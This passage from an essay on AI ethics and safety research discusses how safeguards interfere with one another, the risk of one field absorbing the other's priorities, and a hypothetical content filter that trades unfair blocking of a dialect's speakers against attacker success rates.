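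The second opportunity is to study how safeguards interfere with one another. They cite earlier work which found that methods for reducing toxic language had made models biased against marginalised groups. Yet none of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged ones. Bridging researchers have therefore done the least work on problems like the filter's, in which a defence against attackers burdens one group of users most.

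Joint work could let one field's priorities absorb the other's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do, that bridging the fields can produce a false consensus, and that it might dilute meaningful regulation. They argue for working together on shared problems, not for merging the communities or their philosophies. Separate fields can pursue different ideas, and open confrontation sometimes exposes assumptions that polite cooperation would leave unexamined.

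The European code partly supports the worry about absorption. Its definitions of validity suit either field, but it requires tiers only for the risks that mostly concern frontier-risk researchers. A company with a limited budget will probably spend it on the tests that can stop a release. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were reporting less about bias, which fits this concern but doesn't show that work on catastrophic risk was the cause. The code's chapter was also about systemic risk from the start, so it isn't a clear case of one side taking over a balanced project.

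Absorption could also happen in the other direction. If regulators accepted only measures that researchers had traced to a harm someone experienced, they would reject every test of a model's ability to help cause a pandemic. If they ranked harms by how often users reported them, weapons would rank near the bottom.

A developer can reduce both dangers by using the same tools and data for both tests but setting a separate pass mark for each, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. The invented thresholds in the filter example require that no group has more than 2% of its harmless messages blocked and that an attacker has no more than a 20% chance of getting through within 20 tries. None of the three settings meets both requirements, so the developer would have to improve the filter or add another safeguard. Closing accounts would get the best result on a single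 safety score that gave most weight to attacks, even though more than half of the dialect's speakers could lose their accounts within a month.
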